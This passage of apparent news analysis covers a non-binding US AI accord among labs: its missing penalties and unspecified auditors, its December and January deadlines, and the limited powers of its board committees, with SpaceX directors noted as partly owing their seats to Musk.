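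The accord isn't legally binding, contains no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that the accord also doesn't specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test. The auditor's job is to assess whether a lab's controls work as intended, so a lab could pass while doubling its spending or shortening its tests if its executives had planned to do so.

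The signatories agreed on deadlines at a meeting on 3 December, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They are to form the internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committees meet by then.

The committees should help directors who want to restrain an executive but lack information. They will help less where directors and owners also want speed. The accord tasks the committees with making sure companies fix problems, but gives them no legal powers or duties like those of OpenAI's safety committee. At SpaceX, even directors who don't work for the company will partly owe their seats to Musk, whom they are supposed to check.
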